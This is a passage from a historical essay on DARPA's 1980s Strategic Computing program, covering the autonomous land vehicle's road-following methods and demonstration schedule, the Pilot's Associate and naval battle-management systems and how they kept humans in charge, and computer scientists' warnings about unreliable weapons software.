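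In May 1985 the computers needed 2.4 seconds for each picture, while the steering needed a correction every 0.04 seconds. The vehicle therefore always drove along a path based on an old picture. Lowrie and colleagues calculated how old the picture could be. They wanted to stay within half a meter of the center line, and they estimated the error as 0.3 meters plus 2 percent of the distance driven along one path. The error reaches half a meter after 10 meters, so the vehicle could not use a path for longer than that. Each path also had to last from the moment the camera took its picture until the path from the next picture was ready, which is twice the processing time. If *v* is the speed and *T* the processing time for one picture, then

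2*vT* < 10 meters.

At 5 km/h, or 1.4 meters per second, *T* must be less than 3.6 seconds. At 10 km/h the limit falls to 1.8 seconds, and Leighty and Lane report that the vehicle took 1.75 seconds per picture at that speed. At 20 km/h the limit would be 0.9 seconds, unless the engineers could describe the road farther ahead. Higher required speeds left less time to analyze the road, which favored quick, crude methods over slow, accurate ones.

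Martin Marietta's most dependable way of finding the road was to subtract the blue part of the picture from the red part, which made the bluish pavement stand out from the reddish dirt beside it. But heavy vehicles caused errors by tracking dirt onto the pavement, as did the low fall sun glittering off polished pebbles in the tarmac. Tree shadows and repair patches caused more errors, and the same software could work one day and fail the next.

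A flat picture does not show how far away anything is, so even with a correct outline of the road, the programmers had to assume something about the road's shape to work out distances. They went through four assumptions.

The "vanishing point" algorithm, based on Maryland's research, treated the two edges of the road as parallel. Parallel lines appear to meet at a point in the distance, and the position of that point shows how the road slopes. The method worked well enough in the laboratory, but outdoors a pothole at the side of the road could make the edges seem to spread apart instead of converging. The algorithm then calculated a road that folded back over the top of the vehicle.

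The engineers replaced it with the "flat-earth" algorithm, which assumed the road was flat and level with the ground under the wheels, so that simple geometry could give the distance. If a camera is 3 meters up and a point on the road appears 10 degrees below the horizontal, the point is 17 meters away. The calculation was fast, but it gave wrong distances on hills, in valleys, and whenever the vehicle's body rocked on its undercarriage. In this example, a two-degree error in the camera's angle could turn 17 meters into 21.

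The "hill-and-dale" algorithm allowed for slopes by assuming the road always had the same width. If the road seemed to widen or narrow in the distance, the software raised or lowered its estimate of that part's height until the width matched. This worked better on uneven ground, provided the outline of the road was accurate. If the software drew the outline slightly too wide, it calculated a hill that wasn't there. The method also failed on curves, which are often banked, and at intersections, where the width does change.

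Maryland's "zero-bank" algorithm handled curves by adding further constraints, including the assumption that the road does not tilt sideways. It was too slow for the vehicle's computers, so Martin Marietta postponed it until the second phase of the contract.

### Building for the next demonstration

The vehicle used the flat-earth algorithm in the 1986 demonstrations. An observer from the BDM Corporation, which hosted some of the project's planning meetings, worried that the schedule was pushing Martin Marietta to cut corners in this way. Turk and colleagues defended the choice on the grounds that the algorithm performed adequately on the roads their vehicle encountered, at the speeds it had reached so far. This was a reasonable engineering decision, but it meant that the test track and the schedule determined what counted as adequate.

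The engineers said openly that they were working toward the next demonstration. They concluded from the first one that they had wasted too much time on things "not appropriate to proof of concept". Advanced Decision Systems, a company working on the vehicle's planning software, wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

Preparing for demonstrations took up most of the vehicle's time. In December 1985, the team started work on the June 1986 demonstration, and DARPA added yearly reviews, which were supposed to be informal previews but required preparation too. In the last two months before the demonstration, the team ran more than 400 tests, including 60 runs over the whole track. The engine wore out before the end of the year.

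The pressure to prepare demonstrations hurt outside researchers the most. DARPA had intended the vehicle as a test bed where university groups could try their own software, and in April 1985 Martin Marietta announced a "national test bed" with a steering committee of scientists. But the staff had little time to set up risky experiments that might contribute nothing to the next demonstration. Because the vehicle had to drive fast, Martin Marietta also neglected questions that are best studied at low speed, such as how to divide a picture into meaningful regions. Charles Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon, feared that the program would sacrifice its scientific goals to "engineering and demos".

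Even without the demonstrations, university researchers would have found it awkward to test their programs in Denver, which was far from most of their campuses. Martin Marietta's computers did not run Unix, the operating system that academics used, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET, the research network, until at least late 1987.

It is also doubtful that the schedule kept researchers from finding a general method of following roads, because there may not have been one. Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who worked under much less pressure, concluded as late as 1991 that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

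The team chose the conditions for its cross-country trials carefully. In August 1987 the vehicle became the first to drive itself across open country using its own sensors, steering around gullies, bushes and rocks. Over about a year of trials it completed roughly three-quarters of its runs. It could reliably detect only obstacles at least two to three feet high, and the team picked routes that had none smaller. The National Research Council report warns that the speeds achieved on such routes don't show what the vehicle could have done on unknown terrain. The committee that wrote it included Kelly and Azriel Rosenfeld, the Maryland professor who had first suggested the vehicle.

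### The New Generation System and Navlab

Ohlander had expected much of this. He doubted that a contractor with demonstrations to pass would find time for his researchers' experimental software, and he had little influence over a vehicle that another office controlled. He was also curious how much a university could achieve with far less money. From the start he paid Carnegie Mellon to run a smaller test vehicle.

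In 1985 he wrote a broader plan in which each of the four AI fields in Strategic Computing would have what he called a New Generation System. The vision system, for instance, would be general enough to run on the Denver vehicle but would be developed separately from it. One contractor or team would build the system, set software standards and test the pieces that other researchers supplied. The builders would have no public demonstrations to prepare for, so they could experiment. About every two years, they would hand over the whole system for use in the application.

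Kelly resisted when Carnegie Mellon asked for money to build new vehicles and do this work for vision. He thought there was only enough money for one test vehicle and that a second might draw funds and attention from his. In July 1985 Martin Marietta offered to run two vehicles in Denver, one for demonstrations and one for experiments, but the company already had as much work as it could handle. Kelly eventually gave in. DARPA never formally adopted Ohlander's plan, and he left the agency that year, but his successors organized their programs along the same lines.

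Carnegie Mellon's new vehicle, Navlab, was a Chevrolet van that carried computers, sensors and graduate students. The university had offered to build two for under $1.2 million, with an option for three more for other universities, but budget cuts in 1986 left it with one. In early tests Navlab moved at 10 centimeters per second. As the Good Science Project explains, the researchers could first try to make the vehicle's picture of the world accurate and count on faster computers later.

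This freedom eventually produced a major advance. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from a person's driving, without hand-written rules about the color or shape of roads. According to the National Research Council's history, ALVINN raised road speeds from 20 km/h to more than 80 km/h by 1991. Strategic Computing's managers had discounted neural networks, so a milestone schedule written in 1983 would probably not have included one.

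The New Generation System was much less successful at combining everyone's research. Carnegie Mellon found that other laboratories' software was hard to integrate and often failed outside the conditions it was written for, so it decided to write its own. Robert Simpson, who managed the program by then, considered making cooperation a condition of funding but let Thorpe do as he liked. Protecting researchers from demonstrations gave them time to explore, but very little of the general research reached an application.

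### Kanade's criticism and the cancellation

By 1987 Martin Marietta and the universities were working together much better. The vehicle had new computers, some from Strategic Computing's own machine research, and it ran software from Carnegie Mellon. The demonstration on 5 November went very well. The next day, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to Denver to decide what the second phase should be.

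Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He argued that the requirements had no connection to the state of research, and that the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show. Kanade's university ran the rival vehicle, so he was not neutral, but Ohlander had predicted the problem before the first demonstration, and BDM's observer had noticed it independently.

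On the panel's advice, DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers. With the demonstrations gone, the vehicle was available for experiments, but few researchers came. Most of those who took an interest wanted pictures from its sensors to take back to their laboratories. The demonstrations had kept some experiments off the vehicle, but there was less demand for such experiments than the complaints had suggested.

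The test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, plus $2 million for related work. The Army might have argued for it, but it had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer objected that the truck was slow, huge and white and would make an easy target. Leighty and Lane had described the Army as very interested in such machines, but in the near term it wanted something more modest. The Infantry School wanted a vehicle that a soldier would guide by remote control, and the Armor School was ready to start with semi-autonomous vehicles that needed occasional human input. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

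Kelly had good reasons for making the goals visible. Congress and the services were paying for Strategic Computing, and anyone could understand a truck driving itself down a road as evidence of progress. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA's spending on vision research rose from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million when the program began, so the researchers who complained about the showpiece also benefited from the program it helped win support for. The vehicle also took vision software outdoors, where dirt and low sun exposed faults that had not appeared in the laboratory. Ohlander acknowledged that a real test would reveal the weaknesses of his researchers' methods sooner. The Good Science Project argues that the vehicle may have shaped general research more than the other two applications combined.

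Roland and Shiman judge the vehicle more harshly, concluding that it stifled the new technology it was supposed to advance and used up money that would have done more good in general research. Their judgment and the milder one can both be right, but about different years. In 1985 the engineers had neither the time nor the inclination to try technology from the research program. That technology reached the vehicle in 1986 and 1987, after they had discovered how hard their task was.

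### Stopping and overriding the vehicle

In 1985 Leighty and Lane described the main means of stopping the vehicle in one sentence, as a "deadman switch", a safety device for halting "unexpected or out of control trajectories". Such a switch normally stops a machine when the person holding it lets go. Neither they nor Martin Marietta's engineers reported how far the vehicle rolled after someone used the switch, how often anyone needed it, or whether a person could react in time at higher speeds. Their technical papers are short and leave a lot out, but both groups treated the switch as equipment rather than a subject of research.

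The software also had safeguards. It gave each description of the road a confidence score from 0 to 100, based on how well the calculated width matched the known width. It then multiplied the score by a number between 0 and 1 that measured agreement with the previous path. It discarded results below 50, so a score of 80 with an agreement of 0.6, which gives 48, would be rejected. If the vehicle reached the end of its path before a new one was ready, it rolled gently to a stop. These checks catch sudden errors better than steady ones, because a path that repeats an earlier mistake about the road's position can still agree with the previous path.

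In May 1985, the software could steer by a surveyed map of the track whenever the camera lost the road. Lowrie and colleagues called this "vision override" and described it as an additional safety factor. The engineers dropped it because DARPA did not allow it in the November demonstration. Nothing else in the vehicle's history comes closer to a demonstration displacing control, but it is a weak example, because an army would not have a map accurate to 15 centimeters of every road it wanted to use, and a vehicle that depended on one could not really navigate by vision.

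The engineers did write about stopping where it affected speed. Turk and colleagues noted that a faster vehicle has to see farther ahead to have room to stop in an emergency or slow down for an obstacle, and they were looking for ways to extend the vision system's range. Because stopping distance is measurable and limits speed, this safety problem fitted easily into a program that rewarded speed.

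The Army planned to include human override in its own robotic vehicles, which would use software from the DARPA project. But Leighty and Lane present override as a way to keep the vehicle moving, since an operator could take over at obstacles that the image processing could not handle. They also described a vehicle that would signal its operator for help when it could find no acceptable route. This is a useful form of control, but it depends on the vehicle detecting that it is stuck.

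A more serious control problem was communications, which Leighty and Lane called the "weak link" in a supervised robotic vehicle. An operator can't correct or stop a distant vehicle if the enemy jams the radio signal or a hill blocks it. They wrote that little technology was being developed to address the problem. It was a practical concern because the Army's schedule called for a platoon of robotic vehicles on offensive and defensive missions by 1989 or 1990, and vehicles carrying weapons after that. For its first vehicles, though, the Army planned to use standard radio, microwave and fiber-optic links.

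Lowrie and colleagues used the phrase "goal specification" for the instruction an operator enters, but goal specification did not come up as a research problem. They wrote that the May 1985 specification was simply to follow the road for one kilometer, and that by 1987 it would be to travel to one point, perform a task there and go on to the next. Instructions that simple left little room for a vehicle to follow them literally and still defeat their purpose.

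The vehicle's history supports only part of the claim about DARPA. It shows that a schedule of demonstrations can displace research that the sponsor wanted and had already paid for, but it includes no proposed study of control that lost money or staff as a deadline approached. The machine's weakness explains the missing research on control at least as well as the demonstration schedule does, because the engineers struggled daily with a truck that lost the road in the shade, and someone could always stop it. Navlab also supports this explanation, since its researchers had more freedom and used it to work on bad light, rough ground and combining sensors. But they were vision researchers on a vision contract, so their choices are weak evidence of what people with other interests would have done.

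Demonstrations could also include a basic form of control when a sponsor wanted one. In 1992, in the Army's Demo I program, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory showed a vehicle that detected obstacles and stopped safely in front of them at up to 10 miles an hour, but did not steer around them.

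## The Pilot's Associate and naval battle management: keeping the human in charge

Strategic Computing's other two original applications kept a person in command. The Pilot's Associate was to advise a fighter pilot, and the naval battle management systems were to advise commanders and their staffs. When users can ignore a system or switch it off, its designers have a reason to care how it behaves. Control was therefore more likely to become a design requirement in these two applications than in the land vehicle, for which the Army had no requirement.

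### Five expert systems and a loose contract

The 1983 plan was vague about the Pilot's Associate, so DARPA hired the research company Perceptronics and several others to work out what it should consist of. They settled on five cooperating expert systems. One would assess the situation outside the aircraft, such as approaching enemy fighters, and another would track the aircraft's own fuel, engines and equipment. A mission planner would plan routes, a tactics planner would deal with immediate threats, and an interface would handle communication with the pilot. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes the same division into two assessors, two planners and an interface. Captain Sheila Banks was the program's chief engineer at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, and Major Carl Lizza managed the program there.

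Air Force scientists at Wright-Patterson did most of the planning and wrote the statement of work, which tells contractors what they must do. One of them recalled that it "evolved as an almost philosophical document", without detailed specifications. This let the government buy research toward a general goal and set objectives as discoveries came in. The scientist admitted the risks were obvious. Martin Marietta's engineers in Denver, by contrast, had to reach specified speeds over specified distances.

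The Air Force also convened two advisory groups, a technology board of leading AI researchers and an Operational Task Force of experienced aircrew and engineers. The task force told the designers what the Associate should do and how.

In 1986 Lockheed's team of eight companies and universities received $13.2 million, and McDonnell Aircraft's team of three companies received $8.8 million. Both lead companies agreed to pay half the cost because they hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the Air Force's next fighter.

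The contract was loose, but it still included demonstrations. In March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve in a simulated cockpit, planned a new mission, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The Good Science Project reports that the computers needed 180 minutes for 30 minutes of flight, but that nobody considered this behind schedule because the planners expected faster machines by about 1990. A second demonstration in November 1989 used a harder mission and less reliable sensor data.

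### "The pilot is in charge"

In April 1987, US Air Force representatives presented a paper in London and Swansea on how a pilot and an "electronic crewmember" could share the work. Both audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, and why anyone needed the pilot at all. According to Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), these questions led to a workshop in 1988 and another in Ingolstadt, Germany, in September 1990, with sponsors from the American, British and German air forces. The paper *Cockpit Automation* argues that the pilot and the machine can work as a team, and discusses when a pilot is most likely to trust the machine's decisions.

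Lizza and three colleagues gave the program's answer at Ingolstadt. Their paper in the Wright Laboratory volume lists examples from a set of "Principles of Interaction":

- The pilot is in charge.
- The pilot can approve or reject a plan explicitly, before the mission, or implicitly by acting. Ignoring a plan must have predictable results.
- Controlling the Associate must take less effort than it saves.
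- The Associate must behave predictably.
- The Associate monitors the pilot, "not the other way around".
- The Associate must report key events, which the pilot defines.

These are real requirements for control, and some can be tested. An experimenter could measure pilots' workload with and without the Associate, or ask pilots to predict its next action and count how often they are right.

A planning program called the Mission Support Tool put part of this into practice. Before a flight, the pilot used it to decide which tasks the Associate could perform at each stage of the mission. The Associate could then take over those tasks when the pilot was busy. Lizza's group recognized that pilots might lose track of who was doing what, and left the question of whether that confusion was tolerable to later real-time tests.

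Lizza's group called the principles a "newer concept" and cited an unpublished April 1990 paper by J. M. Hammer of the contractor Search Technology. By then Lockheed had given both of its early demonstrations. The idea of pilot authority was older than the written principles, since the second demonstration included the Mission Support Tool and aircrew had advised the designers for years. But its formal statement came as the program moved toward a system that would run at full speed with a pilot. This timing fits the explanation that people pay more attention to control as machines approach real use.

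The Pilot's Associate also provides a small piece of evidence for the rival explanation, that the funding structure hindered work on control. Pilots wanted to adjust the system's displays and tactics, but the Air Force needed aircraft that behaved in standard ways. Lizza's group wrote that the amount of adjustment was "determined more by program schedule and cost than design philosophy". A deadline therefore influenced a decision about control, though only about how far users could customize the system.

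NASA sponsored some of the relevant research. *Pilot interaction with automated airborne decision making systems* (Hammer, 1990) reported to NASA on work at the Georgia Institute of Technology. DARPA's program probably benefited from expertise NASA had helped fund.

### From the pilot's intent to the machine's action

When Lockheed's engineers combined the expert systems, each one pursued its own objective, and the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. This was a practical problem of goal specification, because the combined system could fail to do what the pilot wanted even when every part did what its designers had asked.

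The engineers' remedy was a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer the pilot's intentions. The graph connects goals to the plans that could achieve them, and plans to the actions that would carry them out. The software looks for a plan and a goal that would explain what the pilot has just done.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A fighter has 6,000 pounds of fuel and needs 5,000 to reach its target and return. A stuck valve traps 1,500 pounds, leaving 4,500 usable. The mission planner recommends a more direct route that needs only 4,200 pounds but passes an enemy radar. The tactics planner recommends a detour around the radar that would add 600 pounds. The total would then be 4,800 pounds, which is more than the aircraft can use.

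The pilot turns away from the radar and descends. The turn alone could mean that the pilot is going home or hiding from the radar. The descent makes hiding more likely, because jets burn more fuel at low altitude and a pilot heading home short of fuel would normally stay high. The Associate infers that the pilot wants to continue the mission unseen. It withdraws the direct route and proposes the detour, with refueling from a tanker aircraft on the way back.

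The Associate's next step depends on what the pilot has authorized. If the pilot agreed before takeoff that the Associate could manage the fuel system, it tries another fuel line immediately and reports the result. The new route requires approval, which the pilot can give by pressing a button or starting to fly it. If an enemy fires a missile and the pilot has authorized flares in advance, the Associate releases them without asking.

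Approval by action saves effort, but it makes the pilot's authority depend on how well the software infers the pilot's intent. Suppose the pilot turns onto the proposed heading only to get a better look at something on the ground. The Associate might treat the turn as consent and start changing other parts of the mission.

Another of the Associate's functions, according to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, was to identify and compensate for pilot actions that could cause serious errors. Lizza's group also insisted that the Associate must not get in the way of a pilot's innovations, so the software would have to tell whether a strange maneuver was a mistake or a clever idea. The technology was not ready for such judgments. According to the Good Science Project, it could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict the resulting positions.

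### Trust and its limits

Lizza's group wrote that the Associate's benefits would "mean nothing if pilots ignore or shut off" the system. They wanted designers to involve pilots from the beginning and to prepare for the machine's errors, partly because people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. Much of their concern with control was thus about whether pilots would accept the system. Control and acceptance overlap, since pilots have good reason to reject a machine that behaves unpredictably, but pilots can also trust a machine more than it deserves.

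Suppose the Associate gives good advice in 90 cases out of 100. A pilot who always follows it will be right 90 times. A pilot who catches and corrects half of its mistakes, without rejecting any good advice, will be right 95 times. Trusting the Associate more, and so correcting fewer mistakes, would make the second pilot right less often. Another paper at Ingolstadt included a mathematical model relating the pilot's trust to the accuracy of the pilot, the machine and the two together. The organizers counted this as progress because the 1988 workshop had offered no method for studying trust.

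French researchers at the workshop, René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux, were more worried about blind belief. They reported field studies of pilots flying fast and low toward a target. All the pilots left their planned route shortly before the target because of a radar threat. The experts then returned to the planned approach, which meant ignoring the cockpit guidance for 10 to 30 seconds. Novices followed the guidance, which always pointed straight at the target and took no account of tactics. The guidance used no AI, yet it led novices to abandon a better plan. The French team wanted its own "Electronic Copilot" only to propose decisions or present information, and let the pilot decide.

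The managers of the American program, by contrast, rejected an early concept in which the pilot would supervise the machine and approve its recommendations. They reasoned that people are bad at monitoring automatic systems and have little motivation to do it. This is a strong argument, and the French proposal contains no answer to it. But if the pilot does not monitor the Associate, someone has to find its errors before takeoff.

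Banks and Lizza acknowledged in 1991 that nobody knew how to do this well. In a passage that the Good Science Project quotes, they listed several areas where the program needed technology that did not exist. One was the verification and validation of knowledge-based systems, which they wrote was "quickly becoming a program issue". Validation means checking that the requirements themselves suit the purpose.

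This is the clearest case so far of people inside Strategic Computing identifying missing research on control. Eight years after the plan, they described it as a practical obstacle and left it to "the research community", along with gaps in pilot modeling, development tools and reasoning under uncertainty. Nothing in their account suggests that DARPA had canceled a verification project to meet a demonstration date. Starting late was still a disadvantage, because a method for checking thousands of interacting rules would have been most useful while engineers were deciding how to write them.

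The Associate never reached an operational cockpit. Its prospects had faded by about 1991, mainly because important functions did not work in realistic conditions. The Army adapted the idea for helicopters in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface* describes as a five-year, $80 million research contract. DARPA's *Technology Transition* (1997) still listed the Pilot's Associate among the technologies the agency had passed to the Air Force, and said that DARPA had historically measured its success by such transitions. That measure rewards getting a system adopted more directly than finding out how it might fail.

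The discussion of control continued after the program faded. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) contains the proceedings of a third workshop, held in Cambridge, England, in September 1994. The organizers went beyond whether pilots would accept the machine and asked whether there were decisions that a pilot and machine together should never make, and what oversight checks the pair needed.

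### The test bed at Pearl Harbor

DARPA divided naval battle management into two programs, one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii and one for an aircraft carrier. The headquarters program, called the Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program, was also supposed to have five expert systems. One would monitor the readiness of ships and help assign them to missions, and another would compare American and hostile forces. The other three would simulate campaigns, write operations plans and help develop strategy for the whole region.

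The program's manager at DARPA, Al Brandenstein, used rapid prototyping. His contractors installed an incomplete system, let the users try it, and improved it in stages. In 1985 they began setting up a test bed of computers in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters. It received the same data as the headquarters, but they isolated it so that it could not accidentally affect real operations.

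This was a sensible way to control an unproven system. Data from real ships could expose mistakes that invented examples would miss. If the software recommended sending a damaged ship to sea, an officer could discover the error without any ship receiving an order. The isolation also made it safe to try unfinished software, something the land vehicle's team had avoided for fear of failing in public. But it was an engineering precaution and did not produce a general theory of how to keep intelligent software within limits.

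The readiness system, called FRESH, went into the test bed in June 1986, and the Navy and DARPA saw a successful demonstration that August. The Navy set the requirements, and naval officers and technicians tested the prototypes under operational conditions. Their feedback shaped the interface and the knowledge base, which held the facts and rules the software reasoned from. Fleet staff could type questions in their own operational language, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words that included ship names and naval terms. The broader language research also met the plan's goal of letting users add information and receive understandable explanations of a system's reasoning.

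By 1987 FRESH could do in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy routinely used it to monitor its ships in the Pacific. FRESH and the system for comparing forces were fully operational by the late 1980s. The Navy incorporated the program into a larger command system and adopted DARPA's method of gradual development. Roland and Shiman consider the program the most successful of Strategic Computing's original applications.

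The carrier program began with work Carnegie Mellon had been doing since the 1970s. Its software was meant to recognize threats to a group of ships and recommend responses. The Navy installed it on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986, tried it in fleet exercises that May, and took an improved version on a six-month tour. The system was useful even though it could not keep up with events in real time.

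Secrecy made this system harder to check. Many of the Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearance and did not want one, so they developed the software with made-up data. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory in San Diego, whose staff added the classified knowledge. The Navy removed that knowledge before returning the software, so the people who best understood the program could not see the information it used at sea. The Navy sent staff to Pittsburgh for long visits, which helped, but neither side alone could easily have found an error caused by the code and the secret information in combination.

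The two naval systems and the Pilot's Associate weaken the claim that milestones always keep out work on control. All three belonged to the same DARPA program as the land vehicle and had to perform in demonstrations, yet their developers worked on authority, predictability or safe testing. The Navy and Air Force wanted this work, helped pay for the systems, and supplied people who would notice a useless recommendation. The systems' looser requirements probably helped too, because developers could change their aims when users complained.

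### What acceptance by users left out

User judgment is a weak check on errors that users share with the system. FRESH recommended ships based partly on their readiness. If the readiness reports were too optimistic, the software would choose the wrong ship, and an officer who read the same reports might agree. Experts who supply a system's rules can also pass on their own blind spots.

A system may also lack rules it needs. In their research on flight planning, Smith, McCoy and colleagues observed that a computer's model of any complex task is likely to be incomplete, which makes the system "brittle" in situations its designers did not anticipate. One proposed remedy they discussed was cooperation between people and computers, which was also the idea behind the Pilot's Associate. Such cooperation works only if the person recognizes that the situation is unusual and has time to take over.

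Faster planning can reduce that time. An officer who has spent fifteen hours assigning ships has seen most of the reasons for the plan, while one who receives it after 90 minutes may have to take more on trust. DARPA later tried to speed up much more dangerous decisions through an experiment in nuclear war planning, which began in 1988 and had joined Strategic Computing by 1990. The experiment aimed to cut the time needed to retarget strategic weapons from eight hours to three minutes, even during an enemy attack. A person could formally remain in charge of such a system and still have little chance to check its work.

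Other machines would have no operator present. In the summer of 1986, while Navy officers were trying out FRESH, DARPA awarded contracts to seven industrial teams for "smart weapons". One was an autonomous aircraft that would fly far behind enemy lines, find targets and bomb them. A pilot's preferences could not guide it after launch, and nobody on board could reject its plan.

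## Computer scientists' warnings about unreliable weapons software, 1983–1988

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group of computer scientists, had been campaigning against uncrewed weapons for three years when DARPA ordered an uncrewed bomber in 1986. CPSR began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Its members worried about nuclear war and the role of computers in nuclear weapons. They incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer who chaired CPSR, recalled that it was "basically a single-problem organization" for its first few years.

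Reagan's proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative, known as Star Wars. Sensors and weapons, many of them in space, would find Soviet missiles and destroy them while their engines were still burning, as they traveled through space, or as they came down. The initiative had its own Pentagon office, which took over existing research worth $1.6 billion from DARPA and other agencies and received $400 million in new money. People easily confused it with Strategic Computing, partly because Cooper had named both. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes a 1988 paper by Chris Hables Gray, who considered the software for running a missile defense part of Strategic Computing conceptually, though not administratively. Much of the dispute over weapons software was about missile defense, so the dispute is only indirect evidence of how DARPA's own funding worked.

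### The argument from unforeseen situations

In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote CPSR's assessment of the Strategic Computing plan. *Computers and People* reprinted it in 1985 from *Communications of the ACM*. Ornstein had helped build DARPA's own network, the ARPANET. The three objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations, but not to the technology base or to military projects as such, and they accepted that AI was an important technology.

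The computer scientists started from DARPA's reasoning that faster weapons push commanders to rely on computers. DARPA also argued that battles were becoming too unpredictable for existing, inflexible programs, so commanders had to fall back on people, who couldn't handle the speed and complexity without help. It therefore proposed a new generation of computers that could respond to unforeseen situations, and it expected defense against nuclear missiles to depend on them almost completely.

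Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought the last step failed. Any computer system, with or without AI, responds appropriately only in a limited range of situations. Outside that range, a person uses common sense, drawing on an enormous background of experience in unpredictable ways. Someone who gives a friend directions to their house does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tire, because the friend will work it out. Nobody knows beforehand which parts of this background will matter, so it is very hard to write down as rules. DARPA wanted expert systems for war because war is full of unexpected events, but the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child, and an unexpected event could make them behave bizarrely.

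The computer scientists' evidence came from the computers that warned the United States of missile attacks. These computers regularly gave false alarms, and some had triggered the early stages of a full alert. The causes included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip that inserted numbers into a message reporting how many missiles were coming, and an operator who mounted a training tape on the wrong drive. People had prevented disaster each time because they had judgment and, so far, enough time to use it.

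This evidence is limited because the designers of the warning system made it oversensitive on purpose, since people would check its alarms. The designers of an automatic weapon would presumably make it require stronger evidence before it fired. But then it would miss some real attacks, and somebody would have to decide in advance how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed attack, a number nobody has to specify as long as people check the alarms.

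The claim about common sense was right about programs built from hand-written rules but has held up poorly for AI in general. Later systems acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge by training on text, without anyone writing it down as rules. A weaker version of the argument still holds. Engineers can test a system only in situations they think of, and good results there do not establish what it will do in others.

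The assessment did not recommend giving the decisions back to people. It said there might be no way to decide reliably in such circumstances, "with computers or with humans". Weapons had become faster and more powerful, and planners were further removed from the fighting, so a mistake could have enormous consequences before anyone could correct it. The assessment described this as a political problem and "intelligent" weapons as a futile attempt to solve it with technology.

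They also noted that DARPA planned to manage the research through strict timetables, goals closely tied to military needs, and applications chosen to drive the technology's development. But they did not argue that these arrangements would displace work on reliability, although they had good reason to look for faults in the plan.

### Cooper at the Senate, and DARPA's reply

On 25 April 1984, Cooper appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee with George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of the missile-defense program. They acknowledged that a laser in space would have to fire at extremely short notice to hit missiles whose engines were still burning. The White House might not have time to decide whether to fire, and a computer might have to make the decision.

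According to a Los Angeles Times account reprinted in Computers and People, Senator Paul Tsongas then suggested running R2-D2, the robot from the film *Star Wars*, for president, because "at least he'd be on line all the time". He demanded to know whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. "I certainly haven't," Keyworth said. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether an error might provoke the Soviet Union into launching a real attack. Even a purely defensive weapon could do this. If the laser destroyed a Soviet rocket carrying a satellite, for example, Moscow might take it as the start of a war. When Biden began to suppose that the president himself made a mistake, Cooper interrupted: "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

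Roland and Shiman, who used the hearing record, report that Cooper dismissed the question of timing as hypothetical, called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden told Cooper he was now convinced that he did not want "the program in the hands of a man like you".

Tsongas had asked about authority and Biden about the consequences of error, which are both questions of control. Cooper assumed in his answer that the danger lay in human mistakes, which better computers would prevent, while CPSR worried that the computers would make mistakes too.

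Cooper defended the missile-defense program even though he and his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, doubted that it could work and feared that it would drain money from worthier projects. Cooper later said that he had gotten rid of as much of DARPA's missile-defense technology as he could by handing it to the new office. Strategic Computing's managers could then insist that their program had nothing to do with Star Wars.

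Pentagon officials told Congress that, with automated weapons in general, "men and computers will operate as collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems", according to a 1984 trade-press report by Schwartz. This was a fair description of the Pilot's Associate, but not of a laser that would have to fire before anyone could be consulted, or of an aircraft bombing targets far behind enemy lines on its own.

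Cooper replied to CPSR's assessment in *Communications of the ACM* in March 1985, a month after the journal published it, and Ornstein and two others responded in August. Software critics held that nobody knew how to write an error-free program complex enough to run a missile defense. William Perry, a future secretary of defense, and Duane Adams, a future deputy director of DARPA, sided with DARPA against these critics in an appendix to the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1985).

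The criticism did DARPA little harm. Roland and Shiman write that CPSR's opposition enhanced Strategic Computing's credibility in the Pentagon. Most computer scientists welcomed the program. Many doubted DARPA's promises but seemed to regard the exaggeration as DARPA's problem, and they worried more that all the money would go to the established centers. In 1985 a participant at a conference on Strategic Computing said the program was already a success because "We've got the money".

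### Parnas's resignation

The most influential critic was a defense insider, David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from the Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which the missile-defense office had asked to identify the computer science problems that stood in the way of an effective system. The New York Times (1985) reported that Parnas had worked full time at the Office of Naval Research from 1980 to 1982, had helped develop the software for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber, and was still a consultant to the Navy. He told the newspaper that he did not object to weapons development in general.

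In the eight short essays of *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could have good grounds for trusting the software before an attack, even if it happened to be correct.

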